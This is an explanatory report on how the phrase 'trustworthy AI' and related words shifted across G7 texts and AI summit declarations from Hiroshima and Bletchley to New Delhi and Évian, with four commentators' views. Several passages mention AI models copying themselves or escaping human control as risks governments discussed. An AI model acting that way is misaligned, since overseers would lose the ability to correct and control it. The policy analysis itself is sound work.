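# "Trustworthy AI" in the AI summit declarations and G7 texts, from Hiroshima and Bletchley to Paris and after

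## Where the words came from and what they meant in 2023

"Trustworthy AI" is one of a few phrases governments use to describe the artificial intelligence they want. "Trustworthy" usually appears with other adjectives. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 uses "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and the code of conduct that the G7 had issued two days earlier uses "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Neither text defines these words. Judging by their use, trustworthy AI is roughly AI that deserves to be relied on because it meets certain standards, and human-centric AI is AI that serves people and respects their rights. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Secure AI is protected against attack, theft and misuse. These meanings overlap (misuse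 comes up under both safety and security), so it is hard to tell how much the meaning changes when one adjective replaces another.

### The two forums

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Each produced a declaration for governments to endorse. The list of endorsers in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the United States, China, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia; New Zealand joined in October 2024. Besides government officials, the roughly 150 people at Bletchley included company executives, academics and civil society representatives, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

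The G7 is a much smaller group, made up of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The EU is also a member, though it isn't counted in the seven. The G7 began its work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima Process, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that all G7 members are democracies and that most companies developing advanced AI are based in them. The difference in membership shows in the wording. Under the Hiroshima code, organisations should respect democracy and not undermine democratic values, whereas the Bletchley text, which China endorsed, has a good deal on human rights and nothing on democracy.

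Neither forum makes law. At Bletchley the governments "affirm" and "resolve", and they allow for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration needs no ratification and carries no penalty for ignoring it. The Hiroshima code is for organisations rather than states, and the G7 offered it as "voluntary guidance" while governments work out more lasting rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa class guidelines of this kind as soft law, which may help a company manage its risks but does not guarantee that the company will follow them. The G7 later added a public questionnaire, run by the OECD, on how organisations follow the code. According to the UK government, several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.

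### Safety as a part of trustworthiness

Most of the vocabulary is older than ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, finds the term "human centric" AI in an annex to a 2017 G7 ministerial declaration. In 2020 the fifteen founders of the Global Partnership on AI, which G7 countries set up with like-minded states, committed to the "responsible and human-centric development and use" of AI.

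The term "trustworthy" gained its standing mainly from two 2019 documents. One was the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group advising the EU presented in April after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It then broke this down into requirements, including "robustness and safety", according to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, also titled *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

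In May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted its own principles. Its 36 members and six other countries signed up, and the announcement, in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), already had a string of adjectives: "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI":

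- benefits for people and the planet, including growth that reaches everyone
- fairness and respect for human rights and democratic values
- openness about AI systems and explanations of their results
- systems that are robust, secure and safe
- accountability of the people and organisations behind them

The definitions section covers five terms, from "AI system" to "stakeholders", but does not define "trustworthy". Readers have to infer its meaning from the principles. Under the fourth principle, a system should work appropriately throughout its life, even with foreseeable misuse, and pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

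In both documents, safety is one requirement for trustworthiness, so a safe system may still be untrustworthy because it is opaque or unfair. From the start, the OECD also had a commercial reason for choosing the word. In its preamble, it describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI and hopes to make it a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019, which brought the vocabulary to governments outside the OECD, including China's and India's. When the OECD revised the text in May 2024, it added to the same fourth principle that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

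### The American trio

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises under three headings.

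Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the firm attack them to find dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models' ability to copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four promises came under trust. The companies would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises that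 mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released.

The headings fit their contents loosely. Bias appears under safety as a subject for red-teaming and under trust as a subject for research. The introduction includes publishing the results of safety assessments in the duty of safety, but the numbered list puts the promise to publish them under trust. Cancer detection also comes under trust, though it is hard to see why a tool for detecting cancer should make anyone rely more on a chatbot.

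The relation between the words also changed, which was more important for what came later. The EU group and the OECD had treated trustworthiness as a quality of AI systems that includes safety. The White House listed trust separately, alongside safety and security, and described it as a duty of companies to "earn the people's trust". Because safety and security had their own headings, trust now mostly covered openness, fairness, privacy and public benefit.

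The administration also said that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, later said that the resulting G7 code was "built heavily upon" the companies' commitments to the White House (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, event transcript, 2024). Buchanan had an interest in the achievement, but a comparison of the texts supports his account. Both include the item on self-copying models. Both cover the testing of cyber capabilities and note that these can also serve defence. Under both, provenance data in AI-generated content should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. The code also draws on OECD material, such as the request that developers make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and it includes copyright safeguards that the American commitments lacked.

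The code appeared on 30 October 2023. On the same day, as VentureBeat reported, President Biden signed an executive order on AI with the same three adjectives in its title, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Unlike the code, the order had legal force. It instructed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Its definitions section has 33 entries, including "AI red-teaming" and "watermarking", but none for safe, secure or trustworthy. The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure", while civil rights and privacy are covered by separate principles. The order otherwise left the meaning of the adjectives to technicians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which had 270 days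 to establish guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems".

Europeans did not adopt the American word order at once. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, welcomed the code with the words "Trustworthy, ethical, safe and secure", as quoted by VentureBeat.

### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* opens with the aim of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide" and then lists eleven actions. The G7 did not sort the actions by adjective, so the sorting in the table below is this report's own. An action counts as "safe" if it protects people from harm by a system, as "secure" if it protects the system and its data from intrusion and theft, and as "trustworthy" if it gives outsiders reasons to rely on the system or its maker, including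 respect for their rights.

| Action | Best fit | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment | Safe | Secure, trustworthy |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Safe | Secure |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limits and proper uses | Trustworthy | Safe |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Safe | Secure, trustworthy |
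| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | Trustworthy | Safe |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Secure | – |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | Trustworthy | – |
| 8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks | Trustworthy | Safe, secure |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | Trustworthy | – |
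| 10. Advance international technical standards | Trustworthy | Safe, secure |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Trustworthy | Secure |

Eight of the eleven actions fit more than one of the three words, and four fit all three. Action 1 is the clearest case, since its tests should seek to ensure "the trustworthiness, safety and security of systems" and look for risks ranging from nuclear weapons to disinformation and discrimination. Action 2 could reasonably go under security instead, because it encourages bounties for people who report flaws, a promise the White House had listed under security. Action 3 concerns openness, but much of what developers are to publish is safety test results. Action 9 is in the trustworthy column mainly because the G7 mentions "trustworthy and human-centric AI" there and the White House had put the equivalent promise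 under trust. On the stated test alone, it arguably fits none of the three words.

Someone else would sort two or three rows differently, but the groups would still overlap, which limits what we can learn from the adjectives. If the G7 removed "safe" from the phrase and kept the code, every remaining action would still fit under an adjective, because each one in the safe group also fits another. Specialists looking for structure have not used the three adjectives. Habuka and Socol de la Osa divide the guiding principles behind the code into risk management and governance, stakeholder engagement, and ethical and societal considerations. They also propose, among other improvements, a common vocabulary for AI governance.

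### The Bletchley sentence

Two days after the code, the same seven governments and the EU endorsed a differently worded phrase at Bletchley Park. In their statement of 30 October, G7 leaders had looked forward to the British summit and hoped for an environment where "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" would flourish (G7, 2023). The adjective "secure" does not appear in the UK government's text of the Declaration, which mentions cybersecurity only as a field where AI might do damage.

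In the opening paragraph, the governments affirm that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a manner that is safe, in such a way as to be human ...". The last three adjectives qualify how AI is to be safe, so a country that secured safety by violating people's rights would not meet the standard. The syntax is clumsy enough to permit another reading, in which the three adjectives are further requirements alongside safety. On either reading, "safe" comes first and stands apart. Further down, the governments resolve to ensure "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", where "safe" comes last but is still separate from the other three. The drafters could easily have listed all four adjectives together, which suggests that they did not intend them to be equal.

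The Declaration does not specify what the adjectives require. The only technical term it explains is "frontier" AI, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. A note at the end clarifies "governments" and "countries". The closest the Declaration comes to explaining "trustworthy" is a list of matters that need attention, including transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, privacy and safety, but the governments do not connect this list to the word. The list is close to the OECD's from 2019, with safety as one item among many.

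Safety has a second and larger role in the Declaration's passages on frontier AI. There the governments describe "particular safety risks" from deliberate misuse and from difficulty keeping models in line with human intent, and warn of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They give developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. Their agenda for further work is to identify safety risks, build policies to ensure safety in light of them, and support research on frontier AI safety. "Trustworthy" appears only in the general formula, once about AI as a whole and once about cooperation on "the broad range of risks". Safety is therefore the only one of the four qualities that the governments connect to catastrophic harm, and a later text could keep the word "trustworthy" without addressing such harm.

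The summit talks raised the possibility that "safety" might get a more precise meaning. According to the UK government, participants agreed that common international safety standards were needed and should be "scientifically measurable". Some also suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the companies present agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

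## How the wording changed from Seoul to New Delhi and Évian

Governments agreed six more texts between May 2024 and June 2026. Leaders endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) about six months after Bletchley. The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi produced a declaration. The leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada. A year later, under France's presidency, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed a declaration in Paris, and leaders at Évian adopted the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), an economic text with one paragraph on AI.

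The table compares these with the two texts of 2023. The counts cover the body of each text, including the names of other documents, but leave out titles and the words "safer" and "safeguard". The Kananaskis figures include the annex, a plan for AI adoption by small firms. The Seoul figures exclude the annex on AI safety science, which would presumably raise them. Two copies of the Paris statement list slightly different signatories, and the table follows the AI Action Summit (2025) copy on the Canadian prime minister's website.

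| Text | Date | Endorsers | Adjectives applied to AI | "Safe" or "safety" | "Trustworthy" | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | G7 members | Safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric | 15 | 2, plus 5 "trustworthiness" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; self-copying models; bias; disinformation |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Safe, human-centric, trustworthy, responsible, inclusive | 15 | 2 | Misuse; problems of control; cybersecurity; biotechnology; disinformation |
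| AI Seoul Summit, leaders' declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safe, secure, trustworthy, innovative, inclusive, human-centric | 12 | 2 | None specifically |
| AI Action Summit, Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy, open, inclusive, transparent, sustainable | 6 | 3 | Harm to information integrity; market concentration; digital divides |
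| G7, Kananaskis statement | 17 June 2025 | G7 members | Secure, responsible, trustworthy, trusted, human-centric | 1 | 4 | Strain on energy grids; lost jobs; exclusion of poorer countries |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi declaration | 19 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Secure, trustworthy, robust, trusted, resilient, affordable, energy efficient | 0 | 1, plus 1 "trustworthiness" | Demand for energy and natural resources |
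| G7, digital ministers' declaration | 29 May 2026 | G7 members | Secure, responsible, trustworthy | 6, all about children online | 2 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse; design flaws; deceptive content; harm to children |
| G7, Évian growth statement | 17 June 2026 | G7 members, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | Frontier | 2, neither about AI | 0 | Unspecified risks, including in finance |

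Names of other documents inflate both sets of figures. Without them, "safe" and "safety" occur 14 times at Bletchley, 8 in Seoul, 5 in Paris, and not at all at Kananaskis or New Delhi. "Trustworthy" occurs 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 times in the same five texts, excluding a Kananaskis phrase about "trustworthy, cross-border data flows". One extra sentence can double counts this small, so the rise in "trustworthy" from Seoul to Paris may not be meaningful. The fall in "safe" and "safety" is too large to dismiss for that reason, and length does not explain it, since the Kananaskis text is longer than the Bletchley Declaration.

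### Seoul and the UN resolution

On 21 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution that used the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. The text passed without a vote and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

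The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) also comes closer than any of the summit or G7 texts to defining "safe, secure and trustworthy". In the resolution, the phrase refers to non-military systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. Only "reliable" has much to do with safety as the Bletchley governments used the word. Nothing in the list concerns protection against attack or theft, even though the phrase includes "secure". The resolution used the White House's three headings as a single label for most of what the OECD had called trustworthy AI.

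Safety measures appear elsewhere in the resolution. States encouraged testing before deployment and reporting incidents afterwards, and called for an end to the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The preamble mentions accidents and "malicious actors", but only after digital divides, discrimination and damage to information integrity. A phrase this broad committed no state to a particular view of AI's dangers, which may help explain why none insisted on a vote.

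The leaders at Seoul cited the resolution and used the same trio for the design, development, deployment and use of AI, which brought "secure" into the summit declarations for the first time. The more important change was that safety, the main business at Bletchley, became one of three "inter-related goals" alongside innovation and inclusivity. At Bletchley, innovation had been something that regulators should take into account. The Seoul leaders repeated the three goals, as nouns or adjectives, in five of their nine paragraphs. In two of those paragraphs "safe" describes "AI ecosystems", which presumably include companies and institutions as well as models.

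The word "safety", which later became scarce, appears 12 times in the Seoul Declaration, a much shorter text than Bletchley's, so it is if anything more concentrated. Leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and cooperation among them, and they noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at the summit. But the "particularly strong responsibility" that Bletchley gave frontier developers became a "particular responsibility". A smaller group endorsed the declaration, consisting of the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China did not endorse the leaders' text, which includes a commitment to "democratic values" that Bletchley's lacked.

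### The long lists of Paris

The Paris statement has two lists of qualities that AI should have. The first is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and the second is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Only the last four adjectives appear in both. "Safe" is thus one of ten qualities, counting "sustainable", which appears separately. In the Bletchley declaration, "safe" stood apart from the other adjectives.

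The work the governments announced is a better indication of their priorities. The AI Action Summit statement lists six, including access to AI, competitive markets, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. Safety appears only in the second string of adjectives. To deliver on these priorities, nine founding countries launched a platform for public interest AI, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on work. None of these initiatives tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the word "frontier" does not appear in the statement.

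In one paragraph, the participants commend the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul for progress on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. They add that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Technology companies use that expression, often with the same capitals, for the teams that handle abuse and harmful content on their platforms. Since the participants go on to promise work on information integrity and transparency, the companies' meaning fits at least as well as the one used at Bletchley.

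China and India endorsed the AI Action Summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not. A note on one of the two published copies limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. That copy also lists non-state signatories, including the AI platform Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

### "Secure" in place of "safe"

Four months after Paris, the G7 leaders at Kananaskis called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", replacing the Hiroshima code's "safe" with "responsible". They kept the earlier wording only in the name of a 2024 G7 action plan for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the world of work", which they promised to carry forward.

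The purposes attached to the adjectives had changed too. The leaders wanted AI that "benefits people, mitigates negative externalities, and promotes our national security". A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The term appears four times, and where the leaders give an example, it is the pressure AI puts on energy supplies. The reference to national security also complicates the word "secure", because AI was now supposed to make countries more secure as well as be secure itself.

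The annex has a section on unlocking "AI opportunity through trust-building", in which the G7 leaders describe trust as a way for small firms to reassure customers and open up markets. The OECD had made a similar case in 2019. The leaders also promised to publicise the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, so they kept the code in use, including a long list of safety measures that their own statement did not repeat.

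The wording changed further at New Delhi, where governments affirmed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation for building trust and obtaining the benefits of the technology. The OECD's fourth principle had asked for systems that are robust, secure and safe, but the New Delhi phrase leaves out "safe". "Trustworthiness of AI systems" is one of the summit's seven themes, but the corresponding section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". "Trusted" does not mean the same as "trustworthy", because people can trust a system that does not deserve it, though nothing in the text suggests that the drafters had this difference in mind.

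In the brief section on security, the AI Impact Summit participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration, and such a wide membership must have limited what the drafters could include. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and China had both accepted Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

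### Whether the subject went with the word

At the summits, the dangers under discussion changed along with the vocabulary. The word "risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 4 times in Seoul, once in Paris and never in New Delhi. The closest the New Delhi participants came was to note the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". The G7's Kananaskis text uses "risk" once, for the prospect that AI will disrupt developing countries' economies or leave those countries behind.

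How often a text uses the word "safe" is a poor guide to how much it says about the dangers of AI. In Seoul, the leaders used "safe" or "safety" 12 times without naming a specific danger, although the company commitments they noted concerned severe risks. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers never described an AI system as safe, but under the heading "Promoting Secure AI" they recognised that systems may have design flaws or weak cybersecurity, and that malicious actors may misuse them for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They also welcomed a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting framework and planned discussions on making assessments of AI risk easier to compare.

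British officials evidently saw this as safety. The UK government published the G7 (2026) declaration on a web page that lists its contents under four headings, the first of which is "AI safety". This shows that at least one participant thought safety work could continue under the heading "secure AI", though the page is one government's summary for its own public and does not establish what the other ministers thought they had agreed.

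The subject had nevertheless narrowed. The ministers' declaration does not mention the nuclear risks and self-copying models in the Hiroshima code, or the problems of control that worried governments at Bletchley. It deals mainly with misuse and attack, which "secure" covers easily. The newer vocabulary covers serious harm without an attacker less well, and only the phrase "design flaws" in the declaration leaves room for it. On this evidence, G7 texts still addressed severe harm after dropping "safe", but no longer addressed loss of control.

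The G7 also still used the word, though all six uses in the ministers' declaration concern children online. At Évian in June, the leaders addressed the safety of AI products used by children in a separate call on protecting minors. They asked for common standards to assess how AI models affect "minors' safety". They also wanted providers to add default safety settings that would make conversational AI tools "safer for children and youth", according to Asianet Newsable's *G7, India Demand Overhaul of Digital World for Children's Safety*.

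### Évian, Geneva and Manchester

In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2026) counted 182 commitments in the nine texts that leaders adopted at Évian. None of the nine is specifically about AI. The main passage on advanced systems is in the growth statement, between paragraphs on supply chains and global economic imbalances. In it, the leaders cite the "rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models", a term that does not appear in the Paris, Kananaskis or New Delhi texts. They ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, and ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information. They do not say what kind of AI they want or use the word "trustworthy".

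The discussions at the summit seem to have gone further than the agreed text. At the closing press conference, Macron said that governments must regulate frontier models better, to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). He described plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards, with a ministerial meeting in September to finalise the work. This was the host's account, and the leaders did not include the plan in the growth statement.

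At Évian, trust also meant trust in the users of AI. In the week before the summit, President Trump had told the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might open a way around the restrictions. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the American models to strengthen their cyber defences. In the earlier texts, people were to decide whether an AI system deserved their trust, but under this scheme a partner could qualify for access to a model that no one has shown to be trustworthy.

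The next AI summit is to take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The organisers have so far published a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities. These are to use AI for prosperity and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). "Safe" is back in a summit formula, though it comes last and describes how people use AI. It is uncertain whether the word will appear in the declaration, because the organisers say they have left the framework open to developments in the field.

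Britain has since proposed an agreement in quite different language. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham was responding to the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. The government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

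The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it

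The first guardrail returns to the problem of control, which was raised at Bletchley but left out of later texts. The announcement repeatedly refers to AI safety and never uses "trustworthy", but the second and third guardrails cover openness and outside scrutiny, much of which the White House had grouped under trust in 2023, and the fourth is about public confidence. The compact is still one government's proposal, and the other members of the G20, including the United States and China, would have to accept its wording.

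## Four views of what the change means

Few commentators deny that the summits moved away from safety after Seoul. Some see this as a retreat, some as an overdue correction, and some as a relief. A fourth group thinks the declarations never committed anyone to much. These views overlap, and some critics of Bletchley were no happier with New Delhi.

### A retreat as the danger grew

Writing two months after the G7's Kananaskis statement, Kraus suggested that the turn away from safety might prove "AI policy's most consequential gamble to date". The argument is mainly that preparing for AI's risks takes time. More capable models could help criminals and terrorists mount cyberattacks or create new pathogens, put large numbers of people out of work, or escape human control. Countries with different interests may need years to agree on a response. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic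 Energy Agency, and no one has a reliable way to check whether a major AI power is keeping its promises. Governments that wait until the threat is obvious would have to negotiate a response, set up an agency and develop ways to check compliance in a hurry.

Kraus saw the same shift beyond the G7. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute said it would not focus on bias, which it had promised in 2023 to study. AI companies' joint pledge to protect elections expired at the end of 2024, and no one at the next Munich Security Conference tried to replace it. NATO published a plan that accepts some procurement risk to adopt new technology within 24 months.

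In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, RAND Europe analysts Shamir and Khullar (2025) contrasted the retreat with the rapid progress of AI. At the time, the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of task AI agents could handle was doubling about every seven months, and Anthropic had just released a model under its second-highest internal safety classification. Shamir and Khullar thought the G7 was unusually well placed to act because its members largely control the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. They proposed building on the Hiroshima code with joint research on dangerous capabilities, shared intelligence about AI-enabled attacks, and coordinated disclosure by companies. They thought countries could do all of this without losing their competitive advantage.

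Four months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he thanked the French hosts but asked for "greater focus and urgency" on democracies' lead in AI, the risks of the technology and the economic transitions it would bring. Many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were also extremely disappointed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. Amodei runs a company that competes in the race his own statement describes, and only one of his three topics, the risks of the technology, is safety as Bletchley used the word. Another, keeping democracies ahead, is one of the motives that Kraus blames for the retreat.

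Much of the best reply comes from Kraus. Rules that governments write early may not fit later systems. For example, requiring a single test of each large model assumes that training ends before use begins, which would no longer be true if models kept improving in use. Practical work also continued outside the summit texts, with several safety institutes testing models together and Britain backing an international scientific report on AI safety, though Kraus regards these as exceptions. The point about premature rules is a good one, but it does little to weaken Shamir and Khullar's proposal, because governments can share research and intelligence without fixing any rule in advance.

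### An agenda that had been too narrow

The hosts in Paris and New Delhi did not describe their agendas as a retreat. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists President Macron's themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for all. The Indian declaration opens with a principle that IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". On this view, a summit about the most advanced models had little to offer countries that can barely afford to use AI, and it overlooked harms that people were already experiencing.

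The Indian government also did not present access as a substitute for managing risk. In Paris, Prime Minister Modi called for common standards that would "address risks and build trust" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and of putting human safety and dignity at the heart of AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*).

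Civil society groups had been asking for a wider agenda since before the Bletchley summit. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the organisers had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while a few corporations tried to shape the rules, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions that signed the letter, quotes it as calling the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems.

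By that standard Paris was an improvement, because it addressed jobs, competition and energy. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said the debate on making AI sustainable had entered international politics and was "there to stay". In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green at Oxford welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, although for other reasons they called the summit a missed opportunity in their subtitle.

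The case for a wider agenda explains why governments added energy and jobs, but not why they dropped frontier risk. They could have added subjects without dropping one, since the Bletchley Declaration had already covered fairness, privacy and catastrophic harm in one short text. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group ControlAI, called the Paris statement "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", as quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that also worries about the power of a few large companies, said that the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

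Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) questioned who gains from the new subjects. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published a month before the New Delhi summit, they argued that governments of poorer countries were advertising their populations as a way for AI companies to grow. They wrote that "AI for development" tends to hide who bears the burdens, which include low-paid data labelling and content moderation, mining, and the land and water that data centres use. They pointed to India's public payments system, which its promoters had presented as an alternative to Big Tech but which Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate. They still saw opportunities in the Indian agenda, especially in its promise to "democratise" AI resources, if governments took this to mean sharing control of computing power and data as well as giving more people access to chatbots.

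### Safety talk as a brake on a useful technology

In *Remarks*, his speech at the Paris summit, US Vice President Vance (2025) said he would discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, the subject of the earlier summits, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off. He said small firms struggle to pay for compliance with European privacy law, and some block European users instead. He added that established companies are often the ones asking for safety rules, so politicians should check whether such rules serve the public or the companies. He also suspected that governments would use regulation to control what people may read, and distinguished protecting a child from a predator online from keeping an adult away from an opinion.

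Vance closed with the qualification that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", under which people may build things without first seeking approval.

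A year later in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation went further. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the summits' progression from safety to action to impact but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic", because international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which had promised abundance but which countries left largely unused for decades. Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The speech rejected global governance of AI altogether and offered poorer countries finance and technical volunteers to help them adopt American systems.

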